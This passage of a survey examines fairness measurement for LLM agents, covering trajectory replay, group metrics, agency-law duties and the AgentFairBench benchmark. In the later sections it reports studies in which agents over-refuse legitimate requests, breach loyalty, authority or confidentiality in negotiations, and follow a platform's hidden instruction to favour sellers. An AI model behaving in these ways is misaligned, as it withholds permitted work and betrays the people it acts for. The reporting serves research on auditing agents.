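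*Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies this to search agents. The method keeps the recorded run up to a search, deletes one of the ten documents returned, and lets the agent continue. *CausalFlow* (2026) instead looks for the smallest change to a step that turns a failed run into a successful one.

These methods usually measure success at the task, so a recruiting run that books eight good interviews counts as a success even if it unfairly skipped someone. To explain that person's treatment, U has to score her result, for example 1 if the agent wrote to her and 0 if it did not. The analysis might then find that the agent would have written to her if two earlier candidates had not complained about the commute. This could explain her treatment better than any list of her own features, but it doesn't identify anything she can change, as an explanation that she needed one more year of experience would.

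The table below translates the main concepts. Its last column marks what has no clear counterpart in a trajectory.

| Concept | Predictive model | Trajectory | No clear counterpart for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | One person's features | The state at each step, including memory and earlier observations | A list of inputs that someone fixed in advance |
| Output | One score or label | Every action towards a person, and the final result | A single comparable result per person |
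| Error | A false positive or false negative | A failed task, or a step that breaks a rule | The true label, for most individual actions |
| Explanation | Each feature's share of the influence | An account with linked evidence and checks | A change the person could make |
| Audit | Running the model on test cases | Counts at each stage, replay of components and review of traces | Exact repetition once other people or live tools respond |

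Fairness metrics based on error rates can transfer only to actions that have a correct answer. Equalized odds, for example, can apply to who gets an interview, because a candidate is either qualified or not, but not to the tone of a message, which has no correct answer.

### When a replay leaves the original path

Replay works best if the two runs are alike except for the change, but they can quickly become different. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) ran a web agent on live sites, then ran it again without the option it had chosen at the first step. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in both runs in only 28% of pairs. The similarity between the pages it had reached, measured by shared words on a scale from 0 to 1, had fallen to 0.52. Aghzal and colleagues call the runs incomparable after a single step.

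Their test is harsher than a name swap because the agent could not repeat its original choice. If a name swap leaves an action unchanged, the two runs can remain the same. But the auditor is looking for swaps that change an action, and after such a change the later steps involve different search results, replies and memories. To test a follow-up step, the auditor can keep the recorded history, which measures how that step responds to the name but ignores how earlier steps would have treated the person. Alternatively, the auditor can let the whole run unfold with the new name, which includes the earlier steps but doesn't show which step caused the difference.

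Randomness is a separate problem. Morla and colleagues set a model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, sent it the same request three times, and got two different actions. If the recruiting agent sends a reminder in 80% of runs with one name and 50% with another, two runs with different names will disagree half the time (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5). But two runs with the same name will also disagree 32% of the time for the first name and 50% for the second. A component disparity of 0.5 would therefore be mostly noise. The real effect is the 30-point gap between the reminder rates, which only repeated runs can reveal. Ten runs with each name would not be enough, because 8 reminders against 5 could easily be chance.

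Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, runs the agent many times from each step and reports confidence intervals. But redoing an early step also redoes every later one, so a step that had no effect can seem to have one. Shah therefore attributes the outcome to the latest step at which a fresh decision still makes a detectable difference. This rule found the right step in a small artificial run with a known cause, but it still measures the combined effect of a step and everything after it. Shah leaves measuring a step's direct effect to later work. The method also takes a lot of computation, since testing 12 steps with two names and 20 repeats requires 480 partial runs for one candidate.

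Another way to reduce the noise is to keep the randomness the same across runs. A language model's output depends partly on random numbers. In the method of *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026), the tester saves those numbers and reuses them when running the model again with an edited prompt. This requires control over the model's sampling, which Morla and colleagues did not have for the commercial models they tested.

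Recorded tool results help keep the agent's environment fixed. When the recruiting agent repeats a search, the tester can return the 200 stored profiles, and no candidate receives an unintended message. But if the altered run makes a new search, the tester has no stored result to return.

A simulation can also respond to new actions. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated back office for an online retailer in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. They restore the exact state before a step, replace one action and let the agent continue five times. They then measure how often the agent succeeds and subtract the success rate of a placebo, which repeats the procedure with the agent's original action. A fairness test that changes a name could use a similar placebo by replaying the run with the original name.

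However, Canale and Soulis kept only the 103 of 143 runs whose outcomes were stable under replay. A fairness audit that did the same might discard the borderline candidates, for whom a name is most likely to change the decision. Morla and colleagues made borderline profiles the largest group in their benchmark for this reason.

A recruiting simulation would also need simulated candidates, since no trace records how a real person would have answered a different message. A language model could simulate them, but the results would then depend partly on how it portrays the behavior of people with different names. Replay can test the agent's next action fairly well, but the firm may learn more about effects that depend on a candidate's reply by counting who reached each stage in its real runs.

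## The view that fairness metrics depend on conditions agents do not meet

The accounting firm can turn counts of who reached each stage into a group metric only if the agent did the same job in every run. The firm must also know whom to count, which group each person belongs to and, for some metrics, who was qualified. Sceptics think all of these conditions may fail for a general-purpose agent, and that measuring whole sequences of actions instead of single outputs does not solve the problem.

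### Four conditions

Equalized odds and predictive parity need a fixed task, a defined population, a known protected attribute (such as race or sex) and a correct answer for each person. Demographic parity does not need the correct answer, since it only compares selection rates.

| Condition | Model that screens applications | Recruiting agent | Personal assistant with one user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
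| Fixed task | Scoring applications for one kind of job | Searching, ranking, writing and booking, in a mix that changes between runs | Whatever the user asks for next |
| Defined population | Everyone who applied | Whoever the agent's own search returns | One user, and the few people the assistant deals with |
| Known protected attribute | Sometimes on a separate monitoring form | Rarely on record, though a name or photo may suggest it | Perhaps known for the user, rarely for anyone else |
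| Correct answer | Job performance, but only for people the firm hires | The same for interviews, and none for the wording of a message | Mostly a matter of the user's preferences |

Fairness metrics are hardest to apply to personal assistants. Suppose someone asks their assistant to find a plumber, and it compares six, writes to two and books one. After a year of similar errands, the user has a handful of choices across different trades, which is far too few to calculate a meaningful selection rate. If every assistant in the country slightly preferred plumbers with English-sounding names, other plumbers would lose a lot of work, but no one could detect this from a single user's records. The user also cannot tell whether the assistant serves them worse than it would serve someone from another group, because it has no other users.

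Predictive models often did not meet these conditions either. A firm learns how well someone does the job only if it hires them, so it never finds out which rejections were mistakes. Many employers have no record of their applicants' race. Anyone who rejects group metrics for agents on these grounds alone would also have to reject them for many predictive models.

Agents do change the problem of the protected attribute, though. Conventional audits assume that the auditor has data on a person's group and the model does not. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that an agent can reverse this by guessing from a name what the organisation never recorded. Its example is a loan-servicing agent that guesses borrowers' sex and proposes measures against them, such as freezing an account. The audit used a synthetic log of 6,000 accounts, took the guesses from the agent's written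 reasoning, and compared accounts with similar risk. The agent proposed such measures about 6 percentage points more often when it had guessed that the borrower was a woman.

The bias in this exercise was planted, so the result shows that an audit can find such a bias, not that real agents have it. The exercise also shows that ordinary audits miss some of the people harmed. The agent guessed wrong for 902 accounts and took adverse action against 314 of them. If it freezes a man's account because it took him for a woman, comparing actual men with actual women will not detect this. An audit based on the agent's guesses can, but only if the agent records them.

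### Why a general-purpose model can't be certified as fair

In a paper first posted in May 2024 and revised in June 2025, Anthis and colleagues make the most systematic case against carrying fairness metrics over from predictive models. Many researchers accept that a system can't satisfy several group metrics at once, but Anthis and colleagues claim that a general-purpose language model can't be made fair even on a single nontrivial metric. They go through the main technical definitions of fairness in turn. Their argument is about language models, but an agent built on one inherits most of the difficulties.

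Fairness through unawareness means keeping the protected attribute out of the input. Goldman Sachs used this defence when married couples complained that the Apple Card gave wives much lower credit limits than their husbands. A lender can delete a "gender" column, but ordinary text has no such column. If a text says a woman found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal, deleting "Portugal" also removes the hint that she went to Brazil. Language models can also guess people's age, location and gender from their Reddit profiles. If the accounting firm removed the names from 200 profiles, its agent could still read the colleges, clubs and first languages.

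Group metrics need a target population. A court can check a risk tool on the defendants in its own district, but a language model has users everywhere and learned from text that is not a table of people. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Lechner and others that no nontrivial model can be fair on every population it might be applied to. This is a problem for a developer who wants to certify a model for all uses, but much less of a problem for an employer with a single use. The accounting firm, for example, only needs its agent to be fair to the people its searches might plausibly return.

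Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly, so it needs a measure of how similar two people are for a given task. Two candidates may be equally suited to accounting but not to sales, so no single measure will work for a general agent. Counterfactual fairness needs a causal model of society, which is hard to build for one task, let alone for every task a user might assign.

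In another approach, called fair representations, the developer removes the protected attribute from the model's internal encoding of a person. But a model needs information about gender to answer a question about pregnancy or to help with an email about sexism at work. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) add that a model "de-biased" to avoid racist language might no longer be able to find clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races. Removal is also hard to do properly. Anthis and colleagues cite research that found that methods for taking gender out of word representations mostly hid the bias.

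Finally, researchers who study search engines examine whether the people who produce content get a fair share of attention. The question still makes sense when someone asks a language model for coffee shops in San Francisco, because the user will then visit one of them. If the user asks how coffee beans are roasted, the model can answer from several websites without sending anyone to them. The sites then get equal exposure only because none of them gets any. An agent that reads pages for its user routinely uses sites without sending its user to them.

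Anthis and colleagues still support measuring fairness. They want developers to share data on how people use their models, and evaluators to study particular uses and the harms that could result. Because there are too many uses for people to cover by hand, they suggest that AI systems could write test cases, grade answers and perhaps one day enforce the standard that suits each context. They also warn that a model given this job might entrench its own blind spots.

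They concede that they did not develop the argument mathematically, that new definitions might get around it, and that nobody has established to what extent real systems can satisfy the metrics. So "impossibility" in their title is best read as a claim about general guarantees. Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, is more pessimistic about the models themselves and argues that their current design inevitably produces harmful biases.

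### Fair parts can make an unfair whole

Even if each component of an agent passed a valid test, the agent as a whole might not. In the earlier three-stage example, small gaps multiplied into a large one. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved that a system can be unfair even when every component is fair by itself. Their main results use individual fairness, and one of their constructions translates easily to recruiting.

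Suppose the agent is filling an accounting job and a sales job, and may send each person only one message. Ann and Beth are equally good accountants, but Ann is much better suited to sales.

1. The sales component picks Ann with a probability of 80% and Beth with 20%. This is fair, because they differ in their suitability for sales.
2. The accounting component picks each of them with a probability of 50%. This is fair too, because they are equally good accountants.
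3. If both components pick the same person, the agent sends the message about the sales job.
4. Ann therefore hears about the accounting job with a probability of (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 10%, and Beth with (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 40%.

Two equally qualified accountants now have very different chances. Giving accounting priority would not solve the problem in general. Dwork and Ilvento prove that, for any two tasks on which people differ and any rule for choosing between them, some pair of fair components becomes unfair when they compete.

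Ann may not mind, since she will probably hear about the sales job. But in the main example, online advertising, the competing message is worth much less to the person who sees it. Shops that sell household goods bid high to reach new mothers, who then see fewer job adverts. An employer might notice that too few women see its advert and raise its bids for all women. It then reaches more women without young children, so men and women see the advert at similar rates, but the new mothers still don't see it. The employer won't find this in its figures, because it probably doesn't know who has children and may not be allowed to ask.

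As a remedy, Dwork and Ilvento propose choosing the task by lottery before running any component. If the agent flips a coin between the two jobs, Ann and Beth each have a 25% chance of hearing about the accounting job. But the agent then sends fewer messages, and Ann's chance of hearing about either job falls from 90% to 65%.

An engineer who designs a fixed pipeline can build in such a lottery. This is harder with an agent that plans its own steps, because its tasks may compete for things nobody anticipated, such as the last free hour in the firm's calendar. The order in which the agent considers candidates also matters, because booking one can leave no place for a later one. Dwork and Ilvento show that components that look unfair can also combine into a fair system. Testing the ranking step alone could therefore make the whole system seem fairer or less fair than it is.

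### Fair now, harmful later

Group metrics are also a snapshot, taken at the time of the decision. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what happens to a group afterwards. In their model, a bank decides who gets a loan. Repaying it raises the borrower's credit score, and defaulting lowers it. The change in a group's average score is

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x).

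Here π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the probability that the bank lends to someone with that score, and Δ(x) is the expected change in the borrower's score. The sum runs over all scores.

Suppose that repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's score and defaulting subtracts 100. A safe borrower has an 80% chance of repaying and so gains 20 points on average (0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100). A risky borrower has a 50% chance and loses 25 on average. Safe borrowers make up 30% of group A and 60% of group B. The bank makes money only on safe borrowers, so if left alone it lends only to them, and group A's average score rises by 6 points (0.3 × 20).

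Now the bank has to satisfy demographic parity. If group A is a small share of its customers, the bank loses less by making some bad loans there than by turning away good customers in group B. It therefore lends to 60 of every 100 people in group A, 30 of whom are risky borrowers. Although the rule is meant to protect group A, the group's average score now falls by 1.5 points instead of rising, since (30 × 20 − 30 × 25) / 100 = −1.5.

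Requiring equal true positive rates can do similar damage, but Liu and colleagues show that either rule can raise a group's average, lower it or leave it unchanged. If the bank underestimates how reliably group A repays, a rule that pushes it to lend more is more likely to help. The model covers only one round of lending and treats a refused loan as harmless, which makes cautious lending look better than it is.

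Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank could instead directly maximize the improvement in the group's scores, within a limit on lost profit. This requires a good forecast of how loans will affect people. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) takes up the idea by building limits on later harm into a classifier's training.

The same could happen in recruiting, and faster. Suppose the firm tells its agent to write to equal shares of two groups, and the agent fills its quota with people who have little chance of getting the job. They take a day off for an interview and are turned down. If the agent keeps notes on which profiles led to a hire, it may rank people like them lower in its next search. This can happen without anyone deciding that it should, whereas a predictive model doesn't change until someone retrains it.

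### What agents add to the portability trap

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "portability trap" for the mistake of reusing a tool outside the social context it was designed for, where it may mislead or do harm. Programmers learn to value reusable code, and the same algorithm can predict reoffending, loan defaults or poor performance at work. Researchers also began to write fairness corrections as reusable modules.

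Such a correction depends on its setting. For example, the vendor of a risk tool may promise that racial disparities will stay under some limit if courts use the recommended cut-offs. If judges follow the tool only sometimes, the disparities may exceed that limit, and if they depart from it more often for one group, the promise may be worthless. Even two courts in the same country may differ too much to share a tool.

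All of this was a criticism of predictive models, but I think agents add to the problem because they can change their setting in the middle of a run. Someone has to decide to move a predictive model from one court to another, and can test it again at that point. After booking interviews, the recruiting agent might answer a candidate's question about parental leave or start to discuss salary. Nobody has to approve that change, and a good result for its shortlists is no evidence about how it negotiates.

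Missing attributes and uncertainty about the correct answer are therefore mostly old problems. They get considerably worse when the task and the population change as the system runs. An assistant with a single user, however, has no equivalent among the screening models for which researchers developed the metrics.

### Ways to restore the conditions

The simplest reply is to limit the fairness claim to a specific use. For example, a firm can say only that its agent met a certain standard when finding accountants in one country. *LangFair* (2025), a software package built on this idea, computes fairness metrics from a language model's responses to the user's own prompts rather than to a general benchmark. Restricting the use restores a fixed task and a mostly defined population, but someone still has to collect data on people's race and on who was qualified.

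Xu and colleagues could compute ordinary group metrics for a chest X-ray agent that chose its own tools, because their test met all four conditions. For one of their two datasets, they sampled 400 studies, balanced by sex and by age above or below 60, and wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions whose answers they checked by hand. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025) likewise applies group metrics to multi-agent systems that make predictions from standard income and credit datasets. The metrics therefore fail when use is open-ended, not because a system takes several steps.

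Raman and colleagues accept that fairness depends on context but draw a different practical conclusion. A company that supplies a general-purpose model can't foresee how it will be used, so they would not hold the company to a numerical outcome such as the four-fifths rule. They would require it to study how its design choices affect fairness and to disclose who uses its model. Deployers, who are closer to the people affected, would test their own systems and report on their users and on how the system personalises its answers. These measures would give outsiders the information they need to restore the conditions that fairness metrics depend on, but would not restore any of them on their own.

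For personal assistants, a company can pool runs across users. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) did something like this at OpenAI with millions of ChatGPT conversations. First-person fairness means fairness to the user, rather than to the people whom a system ranks or screens. They took real first messages, generated responses for users with different names, and had a language model compare them. They found no significant differences in quality between groups. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in under 0.1% of response pairs overall, but in more than 2% for one older model when users asked it to write a story. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the report that accompanies the model, still lists a first-person fairness evaluation.

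Pooling conversations across users provides the population that fairness metrics need, but it mixes different tasks. Eloundou and colleagues therefore sorted the messages into 66 common tasks, which covered only about a third of the messages. Their automated grader agreed well with human raters on gender stereotypes and less well on racial ones. Users and outside researchers can't pool conversations without the help of the company that holds them. Users also couldn't tell from an average over millions of people whether their own assistant had treated them fairly.

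Their study also relied on the counterfactual test, which avoids three of the conditions. The tester chooses the name, so nobody needs to know a real person's group. A single pair of responses can reveal a difference, although the tester needs many pairs to be confident that it isn't random variation. The test also doesn't require a known correct answer, which is why Morla and colleagues could use matched profiles to test agents' actions. Experiments can also substitute for the many users that one assistant lacks, as *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), a study of personal agents, shows. In its 325,000 experiments with 13 models, shopping recommendations varied with how wealthy the user seemed, and agents often steered wealthier users to more expensive products against their stated preferences.

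But the counterfactual test does not restore the fixed task, because its result can depend on how the request is worded. In one of Eloundou and colleagues' examples, a user asks for 5 project ideas for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. The mix of answers depended on whether the user's name sounded male or female, but the difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some". Tang (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, found that this is a general problem with question-and-answer tests of language models. Wording choices unrelated to fairness accounted for most of the variation in scores and could reverse which group a model seemed to favour.

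## The view that agents need rules for representatives

Group metrics are a poor fit for personal assistants, partly because an assistant mostly doesn't judge its user. A bank that scores a borrower makes a decision about her, and the older principles limit how it may do so. An assistant that disputes her phone bill deals with the phone company on her behalf. Equal error rates don't show whether the assistant was on her side, whether it was honest with the company or whether it stayed within the limits she set, all of which she will want to know. They also don't show whether the company's agent was better than hers, which she may wonder about.

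Some researchers therefore start from the rules for people who act for others, such as lawyers, brokers and estate agents.

### What a representative owes

In common-law countries, these rules come from agency law. The American Law Institute, which summarises US case law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person (the agent) agrees to act on behalf of another (the principal) and under the principal's control. As *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out, agency usually involves the agent, the principal and the third parties the agent deals with.

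Suppose a candidate uses her own agent to negotiate a salary with the accounting firm. She hopes for $65,000 but would take $58,000. The table applies the main duties of a human agent to her case.

| Duty | What it requires | How her agent could breach it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loyalty | Acting for the principal's benefit | Steering her to an employer that pays the agent's developer a commission |
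| Obedience | Staying within the authority she gave | Accepting $60,000 when she had asked to approve any offer |
| Confidentiality | Keeping her private information from others | Telling the firm that she would take $58,000 |
| Candour | Giving her the facts she would want | Failing to mention a second offer |
| Diligence | Making a proper effort | Giving up as soon as the firm calls its offer final |
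| Honesty to third parties | Not deceiving the people it deals with | Inventing an offer from a rival firm |

Loyalty has the least in common with the rules for predictive models. In an example from *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), a platform offers a shopping agent but secretly instructs it to favour certain sellers, even when they charge more. The user gets the item within her budget and notices nothing wrong. Under agency law, she has still been harmed because she didn't get the full benefit of the agent's work. If the platform treats all its users this way, a fairness metric that compares groups will not detect the harm.

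Agency law does not apply neatly to software. According to the American Law Institute's 2006 summary, a computer program can't "at present" be an agent in the legal sense and is only an instrument of the person who uses it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* argues that applying agency law directly is a poor way to understand AI agents and a worse way to manage them, and instead treats that law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) objects that this approach relies on common law and leaves out civil, religious and customary law. But many of those systems have their own rules on representation, so the objection probably affects the details more than the basic idea.

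### Whether agents keep these duties

Some of the duties can be tested. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) had language models negotiate refunds, bills and sales for a simulated principal against a scripted opponent. A run counted as a success only if it ended in the right outcome without a breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. Success rates ranged from 6% to 75% across the 17 models, all of which anyone can download and run. At least one breach occurred in 48% of the agreements they reached.

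Most models revealed the principal's limit more often than they violated it. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit to an otherwise careful scripted agent, the agent's share of the available gain fell from 70% to zero, because the opponent then offered exactly that limit and refused to move. That opponent is tougher than today's language models, which often fail to exploit such a disclosure. Liu also did not test the strongest commercial models, so the success rates may not apply to them. The finding that reaching an agreement doesn't prove that an agent represented its principal well is more robust.

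The benchmark defines a duty not to make false claims to the other side, but the published figures don't yet cover it. An agent that invented a rival offer would lose no points, so a test like this rewards loyalty but doesn't protect the other side.

Agents can also be too guarded. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, found that three of 13 models failed their principal in more than half of the test runs, mostly by refusing legitimate requests, such as summarising the principal's own notes. Li and Shi tried special instructions and extra training, but every gain in secrecy came with more refusals, and every drop in refusals came with less secrecy.

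### Why the usual remedies fail

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) combines agency law with the economics of delegation. Economists start from the fact that an agent knows things its principal doesn't. An employer can't fully judge an accountant before hiring her, and may not be able to tell afterwards whether she did the work well. Instructions are also incomplete. Someone who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform hasn't said what it may sell or how it may find customers. The law fills such gaps by requiring an agent to interpret instructions reasonably, ask when necessary and use its discretion for the principal's benefit.

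To keep human agents to these duties, principals mainly use incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that all three work poorly on software.

A commission motivates a human negotiator because she wants the money. A developer could program an agent to value its own resources, but this would create the conflict of interest that agency law is meant to prevent. Many failures of AI agents also come from a lack of competence, which bonuses would not fix.

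An AI agent is hard to monitor when it works faster than anyone can read and does things its principal couldn't evaluate. Other AI systems could monitor it, but they have similar weaknesses. Kolt sees some advantages over human agents, though. An AI agent can keep detailed records automatically, and researchers can run experiments on it that they couldn't run on an employee.

Enforcement fails because fines, prison and disgrace don't deter a program.

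These are good reasons not to rely on duties that bind the agent itself, but they apply much less to duties on the companies behind it, which do respond to fines and lawsuits. Kolt therefore wants those who build, operate and use agents to be liable. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) places duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour on developers. On its account, a developer can breach its duties to users even if none of them is harmed. For example, training an assistant to maximise engagement can put the developer in a conflict of loyalty.

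Companies have commercial reasons to resist such duties. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) argues that the profit motive will lead platforms to build agents that serve the platform, and that firms that start out serving users may stop doing so. Kolt also raises the possibility that one company runs the agents on both sides of a negotiation. A popular AI company may do this routinely, whereas a human lawyer could rarely represent both a buyer and a seller.

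### New norms for the web

Even a loyal agent is little use to a candidate if the job site blocks it. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that websites often treat an agent acting for a particular person like a malicious bot. US law and the websites' own terms of service give websites almost unlimited discretion to do this, and websites often do it secretly. Pattison and colleagues propose three principles.

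- Delegation means that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an authorised agent.
- Transparency means that agents identify themselves and the people they act for, while platforms disclose which agents they block and why.
- Proportional restriction means that a platform may limit agents only to prevent a concrete harm, by the least restrictive means that works, and at a cost that doesn't outweigh the benefit.

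On this view, transparency for agents concerns identity and access, whereas for predictive models it mostly meant explaining an output. If a person could visit a site anonymously, her agent would only have to show that someone had authorised it.

Pattison and colleagues hope that agents will reduce the power of platforms over their users. People accept default settings, unfair charges and long contracts because they lack the time to do otherwise. An agent could compare terms, move its user to a rival service, challenge a charge or join with other agents in a complaint. It could also choose what to show her based on her own goals, whereas a platform tries to keep her attention. In recruiting, a candidate's agent could search ten job sites at once, so no single site's ranking would determine which jobs she hears about. This would reduce the harm from an unfair ranking, even if no one measured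 or corrected the unfairness.

Platforms object that they own their infrastructure and that agents impose costs on them. Some told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single query can generate 20 times the traffic of a human user. Agents also don't look at advertisements. Under the proposal, a site could restrict agents to control its costs, but not to protect its market position, and perhaps not to preserve its advertising revenue.

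A harder problem for the delegation principle is that many entitlements were granted on the assumption that people would use them at a human pace. A candidate may apply for any job on a site. If her agent applies for 2,000 in one night, it does only what she was entitled to do herself, but if everyone's agent does the same, employers will have to fall back on crude filters. The site could cap applications under the third principle. How much a person can delegate would then depend mostly on such caps, and the delegation principle offers little guidance on them.

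### Who gets good representation

Pattison and colleagues concede that people with better agents may gain at the expense of others. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) call this problem "agentic inequality", meaning differences in power and outcomes that arise from unequal access to agents and from differences in their quality and number.

Availability means that someone can use an agent at all. The product must exist and be legal where they live, and they must be able to afford it, understand it and use it in their language.

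Quality covers an agent's intelligence, speed, reliability, tool access and disposition. Disposition matters because an aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation but badly in customer service. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and tool access to matter most.

Quantity is the number of agents someone can run. A large employer might have hundreds of agents looking for candidates at once, while a small firm has one. Several weaker agents can sometimes outperform a stronger one, especially if they differ from each other, but adding near-identical agents soon brings little benefit.

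Sharp and colleagues think agents differ in two ways from the technologies behind earlier digital divides. Using many agents is more like directing a workforce than owning a better tool, and agents compete directly with each other. A slow internet connection puts someone at a disadvantage, but someone with a weaker agent may also have to bargain through it against other people's agents. Liu notes that in Project Deal, a marketplace experiment by the AI company Anthropic, the quality of the model affected the prices people got.

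The contrast is convincing for computers and internet access, but less so for human representation. Rich people have always been able to hire more and better lawyers to oppose people who couldn't afford one. Sharp and colleagues recognise this and ask whether agents, which are so easy to multiply, need a stricter standard. They don't say what a fair distribution would be, but they find the idea of "universal basic agency" promising. It would guarantee everyone access to an agent good enough to be useful, even if others had better ones or more of them.

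### An auction with equal budgets

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) make a more specific proposal in *Virtual Agent Economies*, based on an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user gets the same amount of a virtual currency, and their agents bid with it for shared resources such as computing power, data or priority for urgent tasks. The agents themselves are not for sale. The result is fair if it passes Dworkin's envy test, meaning that nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

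The following invented example is not from their paper. Agents for Carla and Dev bid for 10 hours of computing time and 10 priority slots. Carla values each hour at 2 points and each slot at 1, while Dev values each hour at 1 point and each slot at 2.

| | Carla gets | Dev gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal split, no auction | 5 hours and 5 slots (15 points) | 5 hours and 5 slots (15 points) |
| Auction, 100 credits each | 10 hours (20 points) | 10 slots (20 points) |
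| Auction, 500 credits for Carla and 100 for Dev | 10 hours and 5 slots (25 points) | 5 slots (10 points) |

With equal budgets, prices settle at 10 credits for an hour and 10 for a slot. Carla and Dev both do better than with an equal split, and neither wants to swap, since each would get only 10 points from the other's purchases. With unequal budgets, prices rise to 40 credits for an hour and 20 for a slot. Dev would now get 20 points from Carla's purchases, twice what he gets from his own, so the result fails the envy test.

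The test only compares what people bought. If Carla's agent gets twice as much done in an hour as Dev's, she is better off even with equal budgets. The test misses this because Dev envies her agent, which was never in the auction, and not her purchases. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that better agents may also bid more cleverly. Dworkin dealt with unequal talents separately, through an imaginary insurance market, and unequal agents would need some equivalent. People without an agent would also need other arrangements.

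The auction also needs someone who controls the resources and can stop people from buying extra credits with ordinary money. A platform could do this for its own computing time, but nobody can do it for accounting jobs.

### When a representative also judges

The recruiting agent represents the accounting firm, but it also decides which candidates the firm will consider. The candidates did not appoint it, and it owes them no loyalty. A human recruiter in this position is still subject to discrimination law, so the rules for representatives add to the older duties rather than replace them. Even a personal assistant judges people when it picks one plumber out of six.

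The two sets of rules can conflict. Suppose the firm has two identical posts, would pay up to $66,000 for each, and has two equally qualified candidates, Maria and Tom. The agent works out from their messages that Maria, whose last job paid less, would accept $56,000 and that Tom would accept $64,000. A loyal and diligent negotiator would offer each of them the minimum they would accept, which saves the firm $10,000 a year on Maria and $2,000 on Tom. If women more often come from lower-paid jobs, the agent will offer women less on average, even though it never considers anyone's sex. Swapping the candidates' names to test for bias would not change the offers, because the agent responds to previous salary, but comparing average offers to men and women would reveal the gap.

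Agency law resolves part of this conflict. As Kolt explains, agents must obey only lawful instructions and must make reasonable inferences about what the principal wants. US law forbids paying women less than men for equal work, with exceptions that courts interpret differently. The agent should ask the firm rather than assume it wants to risk breaking this law. If the firm replies that everyone in this post gets $62,000, loyalty and fairness require the same offers.

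But the firm might instead reply that it wants to pay as little as the law allows. The agent's duty of loyalty then requires it to exploit Maria's weak position. Its duty of honesty stops it from lying to her, but not from keeping quiet about Tom's offer. Any further protection must come from rules on equal pay or salary disclosure, which bind the firm as an employer. Maria could also use her own agent that conceals her minimum and has data on the going rate, but her salary would then depend partly on how good that agent was.

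Kolt considers loyalty to a single user too narrow and would have agents promote a wider range of interests. If the firm's agent then had to weigh Maria's interests against the firm's, the firm couldn't fully trust it and Maria still couldn't rely on it. A fixed limit is easier to apply and check. The agent could work entirely for the firm, subject to a rule that equally qualified people get equal offers, and the firm would answer to Maria if its agent broke that rule. Lawyers work under a similar limit, since they owe loyalty to their clients but may not lie to a court for them.

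## Can unequal treatment be measured in what agents do?

A rule that equally qualified people must get equal offers helps Maria only if someone can tell when the firm's agent breaks it. An auditor can test a predictive model by changing the name on an application and comparing the two scores. But an agent treats a person well or badly through many actions, and it may act differently when it repeats the same task. Several research teams have tried to measure unequal treatment in these actions. In most of their tests, though, the "agent" did far less than the accounting firm's would.

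### One profile, six names

AgentFairBench, a benchmark by Morla and colleagues, uses invented profiles from three domains. In hiring, a model decides whether to advance a candidate and gives a quality score from 0 to 100. In lending, it approves or rejects an application and picks one of five interest-rate tiers. In medical triage, it decides whether to escalate a case and rates its urgency from 1 to 5. Each profile comes in six versions that differ only in the name, which suggests a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Each call includes only one version, so the model can't detect the comparison.

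Five prompts are meant to represent different degrees of agency:

- Decide directly.
- Decide directly, after some extra instructions that make the prompt as long as the next one.
- Reason step by step, then decide.
- Imagine an advocate and a sceptical reviewer debating the case, then decide.
- Decide, with the option of asking for one more piece of information.

The second prompt is a control. If asking for reasoning changes the results, it shows whether the extra length alone could explain the change.

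Morla and colleagues tested three of Anthropic's Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download. The results cover all domains and prompts for Haiku and Llama, but only hiring with the direct and debate prompts for Sonnet and Fable, which makes 34 combinations of model, domain and prompt. The team used 24 profiles in hiring and 12 in each of the other domains, and submitted every version two or three times, collecting 7,909 decisions in total.

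### Why noise can look like bias

Suppose a model gives the six versions of one candidate scores of 69, 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74. An auditor might submit one version twice and compare the two scores to find out whether the 5-point spread is more than noise. If the two scores typically differ by 2 points, the spread across names looks 2.5 times as large as the noise.

An earlier draft of the AgentFairBench paper made this comparison and reported the ratio, about 2.4, as substantial disparity. But the highest and lowest of six numbers are, on average, further apart than two numbers, even if all of them come from the same source.

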